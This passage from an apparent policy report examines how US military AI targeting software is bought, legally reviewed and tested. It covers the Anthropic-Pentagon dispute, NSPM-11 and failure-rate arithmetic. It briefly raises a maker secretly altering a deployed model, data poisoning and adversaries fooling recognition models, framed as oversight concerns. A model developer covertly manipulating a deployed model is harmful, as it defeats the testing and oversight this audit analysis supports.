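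Finally, the government must be able to change supplier, or a damning audit will have little effect. This requires data in a portable format, documented interfaces and help from the old supplier during the handover. Under the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, programme managers are to insist on interfaces that another company can connect to without the main contractor's help. Settling these terms early also makes it easier to refuse a high price. One proposal for targeting software on a new infantry vehicle would have cost the Army about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. The Army refused, but a headquarters that already ran all its strikes through one product would find refusing much harder.

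### Three buying routes

A standard contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules. An other transaction agreement (OTA) is mostly exempt from those rules, and the department can use one for research, prototypes and later production. The software acquisition pathway, which Congress ordered in the defence act for 2020, is a set of rules for managing software programmes. A programme on the pathway still needs a standard contract or an OTA, so a reviewer should ask about both the pathway and the agreement.

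| Route | Review it brings | Review it can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard contract | Market research, competition rules, and standard clauses on data rights and audits | For commercial products, streamlined procedures and the seller's licence replace much of this |
| Software acquisition pathway | Plans for testing, cybersecurity and intellectual property; regular feedback from users; a yearly assessment of the software's value | The slower requirements process and the milestone reviews for major weapons programmes |
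| Other transaction agreement | Whatever the two sides negotiate; larger prototype agreements have usually also let GAO examine records | Most purchasing regulations, including many standard clauses and government accounting requirements |

Standard contracts can be slow to award. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that one could take two years, by which time the agency was no longer buying anything innovative. In July 2025 the Pentagon instead used other transaction agreements (OTAs), each worth up to $200 million, with four leading AI companies. GAO has warned that OTAs risk reducing accountability and transparency.

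A good negotiator can use the freedom of an OTA to obtain stronger retesting rights than a commercial licence would give. But if the negotiator forgets to ask for them, there may be no standard clause to fall back on. The omission can carry over into production, because a successful prototype can lead to a production agreement without a new competition. On the software pathway, the main danger is that retesting will be too slow. Programmes are supposed to put a first version into users' hands within a year and then keep releasing new ones, so a retesting right that takes months to exercise is of little use.

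Whether the government buys a product or a service also matters. Most of the agreements GAO studied were for services, which GAO considers often preferable because AI needs continual assessment. Officials on some of the most sophisticated projects said the quality of the supplier's service affected results more than the algorithm did. But a supplier that runs the software as a service may also keep the model and the logs on its own computers, so an auditor may have to depend on the company for evidence.

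### What two reviews found at Maven

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined four contracts and one cooperative agreement. It found that the Army's contracting command, the Army's research laboratory and the Maven team had monitored the suppliers as purchasing regulations and department policy required. The Maven team had developed its own metrics and procedures and used them to track what the suppliers delivered.

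But the team had never written these methods down as a formal process. The inspector general warned that monitoring could lapse as the programme grew and people left, and that later AI programmes would not be able to learn from it. The evaluation recommended that Maven's chief formalise the process before the project moved to a new owner, and that the Pentagon's acquisition office consider which parts other programmes should adopt.

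This was a good result on a narrow question. Officials can track every delivery that a contract requires even if the contract doesn't require anyone to measure how often the model is wrong. The inspector general evaluated Maven again in 2026, but that report is classified.

GAO's April 2026 report covers the contracts themselves in more detail. GAO chose 13 AI purchases at four agencies, analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, and interviewed the officials involved. It picked the four military cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. One was Maven's image-recognition work at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

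Officials there said the Pentagon had first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. As a result, they could not hold suppliers accountable for the weekly deliveries the project relied on. They are now adding metrics and performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. They also held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff on data rights, but still wanted more training. Their practice of giving small contracts to several suppliers and testing the products before committing to a larger purchase also seems worth copying.

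The inspector general's praise is compatible with these admissions, since monitoring a contract well does not add requirements that it lacks. But the early contracts that the officials described may not be the same five agreements. GAO's sample was also too small and selective to represent federal purchases in general, and much of its evidence is what officials remembered. Maven also does more than image recognition, such as ranking weapons for a strike.

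GAO found more broadly that the Pentagon and the other three agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. The inspector general had raised a similar concern about Maven four years earlier. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. An auditor can now ask the Pentagon for its collection of lessons and check whether it contains any usable contract clauses.

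### Speed and security in new purchases

The Department of War strategy makes its 30-day target for deploying new models a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. In it, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. The department is to track how fast it deploys AI in its leading projects, and to base future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Usage is easy to count, but the captain's headquarters would use the system heavily even if its recommendations were poor.

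The 30-day target leaves little room for current checks. Courtney estimates that permission to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer. He would vary the approval process by risk. Office chatbots would get automated approval in 72 hours, tools such as intelligence aids that another service has already certified would take 15 days, and targeting and autonomous weapons would go through the full process. This seems sensible, provided that officials classify coordination software by what it does in practice, since a supplier could easily describe the brigade's ranking software as an intelligence aid.

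Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act is a partial counterweight. It requires the department to develop a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of AI systems, covering insider threats, tampering and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. The department must then apply the framework's practices to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI, by changing its purchasing regulations or taking similar action. The board that meets monthly to remove barriers to the AI strategy cannot waive these requirements because they are set by statute.

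However, the section also requires the department to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favour speed, and urge Congress to examine how rigorously it weighs the two. The department had to give the defence committees a progress report by 16 June 2026. An auditor should ask for that report and for the department's reasons for rejecting any safeguard as too slow.

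### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Hegseth's strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. This worsened a disagreement with Anthropic, whose Claude models the military had used since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

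Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company set the limits because it knew how the models fail, not to second-guess military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

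The department held that the law already limits what it may do, and that a company should not add a veto of its own. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had no objection to that use. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. That is a reasonable concern when a headquarters relies on one model during a war.

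Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

The two labels have fared differently in court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that one of them and the accompanying bans were unlawful. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and produced no good evidence of a sabotage risk. The government no longer disputed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down an installed model. It argued instead that Anthropic might supply a corrupted new version. Lin noted that the department tests each new model before approving it, and that in making its case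 for the label it had not explained why those tests would miss the problem. The ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the department considered authorised and necessary. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit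 Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still pending in late November, when Morse thought the full court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

An audit depends heavily on whether tests before deployment can catch a model that its maker has deliberately altered. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If tests can't catch such changes, replacing Anthropic does not solve the problem, because the government conceded in California that Claude is technically no riskier than other black-box models. The department says it trusts the other suppliers more, but it is hard for an auditor to check whether that trust is justified.

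Anthropic's limits were a weak outside check because the company could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The military version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. An inspector general should find out who holds them, because they could help identify the uses most worth examining.

Even so, the limits gave auditors inside the government a standard to measure against. If a contract forbids lethal autonomous warfare, an inspector general only has to show that it occurred to establish a breach. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the inspector general would have to show that the use broke the law or the department's own policy, which the department can rewrite. Other suppliers that notice something odd may also now hesitate to ask about it, because Michael's memorandum justifying the label listed Anthropic's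 questions about the operation among the reasons for regarding the company as a threat.

### NSPM-11's rules for suppliers

In June the White House turned the department's concern into a general rule. NSPM-11 bars suppliers from disabling or degrading AI systems, blocking their use, or materially changing them without approval. Agencies must enforce the rule through contract clauses or other means. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* noted that a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it had safety concerns.

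The rule could help auditors considerably. If the government must approve every material change, each approval should leave a record that an auditor can compare with the version soldiers are running. The rule also covers what a supplier is able to do, so a promise not to interfere may not satisfy it. That gives agencies a reason to keep their own copy of a model, which would make it easier to test an old version after an accident.

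A rule meant to stop suppliers from interfering also prevents them from switching off or correcting a dangerously faulty function until an official agrees. If the maker of the launcher model learns that an update confuses launchers with grain trailers, for example, the rule could prolong the use of a model the maker knows is faulty. The contract should therefore name an official who can approve an emergency fix at any hour, and require the supplier to report the fault even if the government decides to keep using the model.

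NSPM-11 also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The order also covers companies working as subcontractors. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reads the order as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But the policies also call for reliable systems and rigorous testing, so an agency could use the same power against a supplier that kept obstructing tests.

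Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year, including for test and evaluation work, so an agency could keep a banned company's model to compare with its replacement. Agency heads must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress. An agency can also lose evidence when a contract ends if the supplier holds the logs, so the contract should require the supplier to hand over the logs and a copy of the model before it leaves.

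A later order, which President Trump issued on 20 November 2026, directs federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their communications or work with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged, and the order also covers subcontractors. A committee that wanted a supplier's emails about a faulty targeting model might therefore have to argue with the White House first. GAO works for Congress, so contractors will also need to know whether the order covers its requests.

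## Carrying out the legal review

A legal weapons review is a lawyer's check on whether armed forces can lawfully use a new weapon. The lawyer works mainly from technical records and test results, so a contract that did not secure them also weakens the review. It is often unclear whether coordination software must be reviewed.

### Article 36 and American policy

The main treaty rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a state that has joined the Protocol studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether international law would prohibit using it "in some or all circumstances". The state can therefore approve a weapon for one use and rule out another.

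More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, but many probably do not comply with Article 36, which requires them to review new weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct such reviews.

The United States has not joined the Protocol, and it denies that Article 36 has become customary law, which can bind states without a treaty. It reviews weapons under its own policy, which the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) described in answers to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. To comply with international law, the department requires an authorised lawyer to give an opinion on each weapons purchase. The practice is older than the Protocol. Army lawyers cleared a new armour-piercing bullet during the First World War, and the department set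 up formal procedures in 1974.

Other lawyers think that even states outside the Protocol have some duty to review. In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Lawand (2006) argued that a responsible state has to check new weapons because no state may use illegal ones. Buchan finds a narrower duty in the Geneva Conventions themselves, which require states to ensure respect for the law of war. On that reading, a state must check a weapon before fielding it, but not while still studying the idea.

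In the United States, the top military lawyer of each service, rather than a single board, is responsible for reviewing that service's weapons, while the Air Force's general counsel handles those in special access programmes. According to the American Society of International Law's summary of Directive 2311.01, the duty covers modifications as well as purchases. Urgent purchases can skip some other steps but still need a legal review. The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) also requires review of commercial off-the-shelf products.

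The ICRC also believes that a buyer cannot rely on the opinion of the maker or of another government. If Ukraine's Delta counts as a means of warfare, Germany would need to do its own review before adopting it, and without Ukraine's combat data, German lawyers may have little evidence to base it on.

### The steps of a review

A review starts with a description of the system and its intended use, because lawyers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. A description such as "software that finds rocket launchers" would be too vague, since the lawyer has to know which weapons the software can task, who approves a strike, and where the brigade plans to use it.

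The lawyer then looks for treaties that ban or restrict this kind of weapon. Blinding lasers, for example, are illegal for any use. No treaty specifically bans ranking software, so this step depends mostly on the munitions the software can assign. If one of the drones could scatter mines, the lawyer would have to apply the rules on mines to its missions.

Reviewers then apply two general bans. The first covers weapons designed to cause superfluous injury, meaning injury beyond what military necessity justifies, and it depends far more on the warhead than on the software. The second covers inherently indiscriminate weapons, those that cannot be directed at a military target or whose incidental harm is bound to be excessive. The Pentagon's example is the bombs that Japan attached to free-floating balloons in the Second World War. Software that automatically sent drones after everything a poor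 model flagged might come close to being indiscriminate, but software that only proposes targets probably would not, since the captain can reject them.

The last step is the hardest. The lawyer considers whether soldiers using the system as planned could respect three rules on attacks:

- Distinction: they may direct attacks only at fighters and military objects.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
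- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm.

American reviews can be quite limited at this step. Under the department's Law of War Manual, targeting rules generally do not determine whether a weapon is lawful, because so much depends on the facts of an operation. The department's lawyers do consider those rules if they receive a specific plan for using the weapon. Buchan agrees that commanders are usually better placed to judge a particular attack, but wants reviewers to examine whether the system makes the rules harder to follow. He imagines a robotic vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather but poorly at high speed on rough ground. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it works.

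A 2023 revision of the manual gives reviewers something more concrete to check. According to The Debrief, a science and defence news site, the revision describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Software can make this duty easier or harder to follow. For example, a model with no "unknown" label has to classify every truck as either a launcher or harmless. If nobody has loaded the list of protected sites, the captain's map may look as though there are none.

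A reviewer may conclude that a weapon is lawful only under certain conditions. In the United States, the reviewing lawyer generally can't impose those conditions alone. The lawyer can recommend training or rules of engagement, but other officials have to issue them. An auditor should therefore look for both the lawyer's advice and the order that put it into effect.

### What the lawyer needs from engineers

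The department has no general list of the information a lawyer must receive. In 2017 the services had their own lists, and the Navy's was the most detailed. The Navy asked for all the system's parts, how they worked, the approved plan for using the weapon, test data, and a comparison of its accuracy with that of similar weapons that lawyers had already reviewed. The Army asked for a description of the weapon, its mission and its "desired terminal ballistic effects", meaning what the projectile should do when it hits. This last item is reasonable for a shell but doesn't apply to ranking software.

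For the brigade's software, the lawyer would need several other things:

- the data feeds, the model version and every weapon that can receive an order from the software
- where and when the training images were taken, and how many are synthetic
- error rates for the terrain, weather and traffic in which the brigade will operate
- the captain's screen, including what it shows when a feed is old or missing
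- the settings that remove or shorten a human check.

Buchan points out that a model can have an excellent test record without anyone being able to explain why, so its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". Its training data may be incomplete or biased, and a model that keeps learning can behave differently after the review. An enemy can also deceive it, for instance by altering a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. Buchan would put the burden on the technical experts to show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defence, stable surroundings or direct human control, or reject it.

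The American position is less demanding. The department told SIPRI that it tests weapons out of prudence, generally not because it thinks international law requires it, and that poor technical performance does not usually make a weapon illegal. This reasoning is adequate for a rifle that jams but less convincing for a recognition model, which can identify the wrong people as targets when it performs poorly. Test results may also come too late. Armed forces are adopting AI faster than they test it, and "the battlefield has become a testing ground", according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

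### Does targeting software count?

If the software itself selects launchers and sends drones to destroy them, it is part of a weapon system and needs a legal review. Buchan applies the same reasoning to Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence, because spotting a rocket and shooting it down are part of one continuous sequence. Lawyers disagree about software that only proposes targets.

The Protocol doesn't define a "means" or "method" of warfare. Buchan uses the military lawyer Justin McClelland's definition of a means as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of SIPRI think a surveillance system should be reviewed if it collects and processes information for targeting. On this basis, Buchan counts Israel's Lavender and Gospel as means of warfare, although people make the final decisions.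 According to press reports, Lavender marks suspected fighters as potential targets and Gospel marks buildings. Buchan would not count software that only maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate.

Buchan cites Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders in support. Klaudia Klonowska reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that such systems amount at least to a method of warfare. A method is the general way a force uses its equipment, such as high-altitude bombing or attacking with swarms of drones.

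*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection as a process of several stages that progressively narrows a pool of candidates. In the brigade's case, the model makes most of the exclusions, reducing 1,000 trucks to about 25 alerts before the captain looks at any of them and makes the final choice.

There are serious arguments on the other side. Lawyers long treated "means" as little more than another word for weapons. American definitions are also narrow. The Army's 1979 regulation limited a weapon system to the weapon and components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect", and ranking software does not directly injure anyone. A 2019 regulation has since replaced it, so a reviewer should check the current definition. The department also has no specific requirement to review new methods of warfare, though its lawyers often review them along with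 the weapon involved.

Another objection is that almost any product can inform a strike. If lawyers had to review every product that processes targeting information, they might spend months on weather software and photo archives, delaying reviews of dangerous weapons. Israel's military has described Lavender as a database designed to help human analysts cross-reference intelligence, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. If that is all it does, a weapons review seems a strange way to check it, because people still decide on the strike and lawyers may advise them.

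The argument based on human approval is the weaker of the two. A lawyer who advises on one strike sees one truck for a few minutes, and the case file doesn't show that four in five of the model's alerts are wrong. Somebody has to look at the model's whole record, and a weapons review is a natural time to do it. The concern about breadth is stronger, but a narrower test could address it. Lawyers could review software that names or ranks targets, or matches weapons to them, and leave out software that only supplies facts to the people who do this. There would still be borderline cases, such as a map that colours some buildings red.

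Governments have said little to settle whether legal reviews must cover decision support systems. The Netherlands and Switzerland stated in 2017 that a review of a missile must consider any targeting sensor that forms a critical part of the missile system. This covers software built into a weapon, but does not clearly cover a ranking tool used in a headquarters. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 repeats the duty to review all new weapons, means and methods, which could include targeting software but does not expressly mention it. No government appears to have published a review of a decision support system.

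The United States could extend its legal reviews without deciding what counts as a "means of warfare". In 2017 the Air Force already required reviews of "cyber capabilities" as well as weapons, and a similar rule could cover targeting software. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, also looks to cyber reviews for criteria on which AI tools deserve scrutiny. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the Defense Department's acquisition directive already requires both weapons and information systems to comply with the law of armed conflict. Targeting software therefore has to be lawful whether or not it is classed as a weapon, but there may be no requirement for a lawyer to check it before soldiers use it.

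### When a change reopens the review

A lawyer can't review every weekly release of coordination software from the beginning. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, such as turning a program that defends a state's own networks into one that attacks the enemy's. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count as material.

Official rules vary. Britain's defence ministry has stated that any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review, while Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. In the US Army, soldiers who substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidate the original legal opinion. For the brigade's software, Buchan's test might work out like this:

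| Change | New legal review? |
|---|---|
| The map loads faster | No |
| Engineers retrain the model on new pictures of the same launchers in similar terrain | Probably not, if fresh tests match the results that the lawyer saw |
| Engineers lower the confidence score at which the model raises an alert | Yes, if this adds many false alerts |
| Another company's model replaces the one that proposes targets | Yes, because the old test results no longer apply |
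| The model learns to find a new kind of target | Yes |
| A unit connects the software to armed drones or an aircraft's fire-control computer | Yes, because it may now be part of a weapon system |
| A new setting lets the software strike without the captain's approval | Yes, and it may also need a senior review |

As with senior reviews, small changes can add up, so engineers should compare each release with the version the lawyer reviewed. This is difficult if the model learns from soldiers' reactions, as Welch suggested NGC2's models do, because it could change without a new release. The programme office could freeze the model between reviews, or require a new review if error rates exceed set limits.

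Legal review can be too slow when a weapon needs urgent changes. Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, writing for the Lieber Institute at West Point, discuss an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that an autonomous weapon no longer recognises them. Engineers might need to retrain the weapon within hours, but a new Army review has to go through a central office. McKee and Colclough suggest letting unit lawyers write preliminary reviews, letting regional headquarters approve changes to a system whose basic design the central office has already reviewed, or having a board put urgent cases first. They also want a clearer definition of a substantial modification.

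Approving a basic design in advance seems the most promising of these options, provided the approval sets measurable limits. In the case of the disguised tanks, a regional lawyer could then accept a retrained model if its rate of false alerts on civilian vehicles stayed below a fixed limit. Without such a limit, the lawyer nearest the fighting would have to judge the model in a few hours while the commander waited. Buchan doubts that lawyers in the field will always have the technical knowledge to do this, or access to the right experts.

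These rules assume that somebody has already reviewed the software. The Cove proposes that Australia explicitly require another review whenever the model in a decision support system is updated, retrained or replaced. It cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as an example of how suddenly a supplier can change. Requiring a review for every update would probably be too broad, but requiring one for every replacement would be easy to follow and audit.

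### From open desert to a city

Suppose the Army has approved a model that spots military vehicles in open desert. When it finds one, an officer checks the picture and can send an armed drone. Lawyers reviewed the model and drone together as a weapon system, and their opinion assumed daylight, open ground and very few civilian cars. A year later, engineers retrain the model on pictures of streets, and the headquarters begins using it in a city.

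The programme office might call this a routine update, because the software does the same job and still finds 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. In the desert, the drones filmed 200 vehicles a day, half of them military, so the model gave 95 correct alerts and one false alert. In the city, they film 10,000 a day, only 20 of them military, so the model gives 19 correct alerts and about 100 false ones.

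The intended use and the likely effects have changed substantially, so the lawyer should reopen the review. The description needs rewriting first and should include the new camera angles, the kinds of vehicles fighters use in the city and the number of alerts each officer has to check in an hour.

The warhead is the same, so the earlier finding on superfluous injury still stands, but the result of the treaty check may not. For example, if a drone carries an incendiary weapon, international rules restrict its use from the air near concentrations of civilians, which hardly mattered in the desert. The system is probably not inherently indiscriminate as long as an officer can reject each false alert. It would be much harder to defend if the drones attacked based on the model's alerts without an officer's review.

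Most of the work concerns the rules on attacks. For distinction, the lawyer needs to know what the model misclassifies as a military vehicle, and the officers need to know if the false alerts are mostly delivery vans and ambulances. For proportionality, the lawyer should find out whether the software's estimate of civilian harm includes people inside buildings, because a tool made for the desert may count only those in view. For precautions, testers should check whether officers can reject false alerts as fast as they arrive.

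The lawyer might conclude that the retrained model is lawful for deciding where to point a camera, but that no drone should attack until a second source confirms the target. Since the lawyer can't order this alone, the commander would have to put the requirement into the rules for the operation. It would be better still for engineers to disable the strike button for targets inside the city until someone enters the second source. An auditor could then test the restriction instead of relying on officers to remember a paragraph in a legal opinion.

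If the headquarters wanted the software in two days, there might not be time to answer these questions. The headquarters could still use the model to point cameras while the testing continued.

### Secrecy, independence and misuse

Outsiders can rarely read a weapons review. The Pentagon keeps its opinions private because they are confidential legal advice and may contain trade secrets or classified information. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) pointed out that states have no duty to share their reviews, and that the reviews have no international oversight or agreed standard. It can even be hard to establish whether a country carries out reviews. Buchan lists Israel among those that do, while an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* says that Israel, unlike the United States, has not adopted the practice.

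The usual objection to publishing a review is that it could show an enemy a weapon's weaknesses. That is true of a model's error rates, which would help an enemy hide from it. As a compromise, the ICRC (2016) asks states to share how they review weapons, but not necessarily what they decide. Outsiders can then see whether a procedure exists, but not whether a lawyer applied it well to a particular system. Auditors inside the government can check more. The Army and Navy told SIPRI that they keep permanent files of their legal opinions, so an inspector general with the right clearance could compare the version of a system that was reviewed with the version in use.

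The reviewing lawyers also work for the service that wants the weapon. The department describes them as supporting the buying process, not leading it. A lawyer who delays a popular system may come under pressure, particularly when the department measures success by speed. An outside lawyer, though, would struggle to get the classified plans and the engineers' time. Military lawyers also have a chain of command separate from the programme office, and they often ask colleagues elsewhere in the department to concur. A file of approvals with no questions in it would be worrying. Signs of independence that an auditor can look for include an opinion written before the decision to buy, a request for more tests, or a change made to the system because a lawyer objected.

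Finally, soldiers can use a lawful weapon unlawfully. An officer could send an approved drone to attack an ambulance, and the review would not have prevented it. Defenders of reviews reply that reviews were never meant to prevent misuse, which is dealt with by training, legal advice on operations and criminal law. This is a fair answer for a rifle, but the line between use and misuse is less clear with targeting software. Buchan gives the example of Where's Daddy?, another Israeli system, which tracks suspected fighters to their homes. Strikes on homes are its expected use, so Buchan argues that a reviewer must warn commanders about the risk to families and neighbours and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack.

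The same reasoning applies to less dramatic habits. In the first review of the brigade's software, the lawyer may assume that captains examine each alert carefully. If the logs later show that captains approve most alerts in eight seconds, that is now the software's normal use, and the lawyer should review it again on that basis.

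## Testing the system before and after fielding

The lawyer's opinion depends on error rates that testers have to measure. These rates are hard to measure for coordination software because whether a strike goes wrong depends on the model, the network, the drones, the enemy and the captain. Most of these differ from one exercise to the next. Testers start with single parts, move on to the whole system, and then keep monitoring it in use.

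### From single parts to daily use

Engineers test the components first. They show labeled pictures to the model that identifies launchers and count its mistakes. They might also give the fusion software data on two trucks passing each other on a road, and check that the map still shows two symbols afterwards. These tests are easy enough to repeat every night, but they only show how a component handles inputs the engineers thought of.

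Courtney points out that the department's manual on testing AI, DoDM 5000.101, requires government test data that is independent of the contractor's training data. Meeting this rule can be slow because the services label their data differently. An Air Force team that received the Army's launcher model might have to relabel its own pictures before it could test the model.

Simulation lets testers run a whole mission thousands of times while they vary the weather, the jamming and the enemy. It is the only affordable way to see how the software handles hundreds of drones. But a simulated village contains only the people its designers put there, so testers have to compare the results with real events. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) accepts that live tests of every combat scenario are not feasible, and calls for continuous checks of simulations. In FY 2025, DOT&E rejected one test plan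 and one overall test strategy because there were not enough resources to validate the simulations involved.

Developmental testing runs the real software on real radios and drones. Engineers usually choose the conditions, and the operators may be experts. The 4th Infantry Division's trial with wrecked vehicles was close to this kind of test.

Operational testing uses ordinary soldiers, a realistic opponent and the unit's own network, so it is the first stage to properly test the captain. It is also expensive and short, and a two-week exercise may include too few strikes to reveal a rare fault. DOT&E judged the adequacy of testing in 26 evaluations in fiscal year 2025, and found it adequate in 16, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. Reasons for the lower ratings included early fielding without any operational test, and test systems that did not represent what troops received.

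Monitoring continues for as long as the software is in use. The programme office can compare error rates in the field with the test results. Before it replaces the old version, it can also run the new one in the background on live data without showing anyone its proposals. Soldiers look closely at the trucks that the software flags and rarely at the others, so they find its false alerts but not most of the launchers it misses. Someone therefore has to review a random sample of the unflagged vehicles.

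The trend is towards mixing these stages. DOT&E wants to use data from contractors' tests, developmental tests and the first versions in operational use, and to build diagnostic tools into the software. GAO has recommended that the department and the services involve testers when they plan a purchase, test in repeated rounds, keep asking users for their views and use digital twins, which are virtual copies of real systems. The department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Mixing the stages suits software that changes every week, but an auditor then needs to know which results came from the contractor.

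### How much testing is enough

Suppose the brigade wants to be 95% confident that the software sends an order to the wrong drone in fewer than 1% of missions. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* missions in a row without a failure would be 0.99 to the power *n*. Testers need enough missions to push this chance down to 5%:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

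The brigade needs 299 missions without a failure to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to support a claim of below 0.1%. If one mission fails, the 1% claim requires 473 missions.

At 20 test missions a day, the first claim takes 15 days to test and the second takes 150. With weekly releases, the software would change about twenty times before the longer test ended. Testers can reuse old results only if someone shows that the update could not have affected them, which is hard when the update is a retrained model. Even a 1% failure rate would have meant 130 failures across the 13,000 targets that Maven helped US forces strike in the war with Iran.

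The formula also assumes that the missions are independent and resemble real use. Flying the same route in the same weather 299 times provides little evidence of how the system will perform in other valleys. A simulator can easily run 2,995 missions, but the 95% confidence then applies only to performance in the simulator.

As with the brigade's launcher model, rare targets make many alerts false, and a supplier's test can hide this. Take a detector with 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of real targets, and 98% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes over 98% of everything else. A drone films 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets:

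- Real targets flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- Other objects flagged: 0.02 × 9,900 = 198

Only about a third of the 293 alerts are correct. But if a supplier tests the same detector on 100 targets and 100 harmless objects, the detector will produce 95 correct alerts and two false ones, and the supplier can truthfully advertise that 98% of its alerts are correct. A test report should therefore give the share of alerts that would be correct for the mix of objects the unit expects to meet.

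Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alerts to about ten. But by the same arithmetic as before, proving a false-alert rate below 0.1% requires testing the system on 2,995 harmless objects without a single false alert. The test set would need pictures of thousands of local farm trucks, buses and grain trailers, so a programme that had mainly collected pictures of launchers could not run this test.

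The number of possible situations also makes testing difficult. Suppose the brigade has twenty drones, and the software can assign each one to scout, relay signals, jam, strike or wait. There are 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, possible combinations of assignments. A simulator that checked a million combinations every second would need about three years to check them all, even with the terrain, weather and enemy fixed.

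Testers have to sample. If the drones were interchangeable, only the number in each role would matter, and there would be just 10,626 cases. Real drones differ in fuel, position and radio link, so testing only those cases can miss faults. Testers often compromise by choosing a set of runs that together put every pair of drones in every combination of two roles at least once. A few dozen well-chosen runs can be enough. They would expose a fault that appears whenever drone 4 relays and drone 9 strikes, but could miss one that requires three drones in particular roles.

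A random sample of 299 assignments without a failure would support the claim that fewer than 1% of assignments fail. Almost a trillion assignments could still fail, and an enemy might push the software towards them, for example by shooting down the relay drones first. Testers should therefore also search deliberately for the worst cases.

### Testing the captain and the software together

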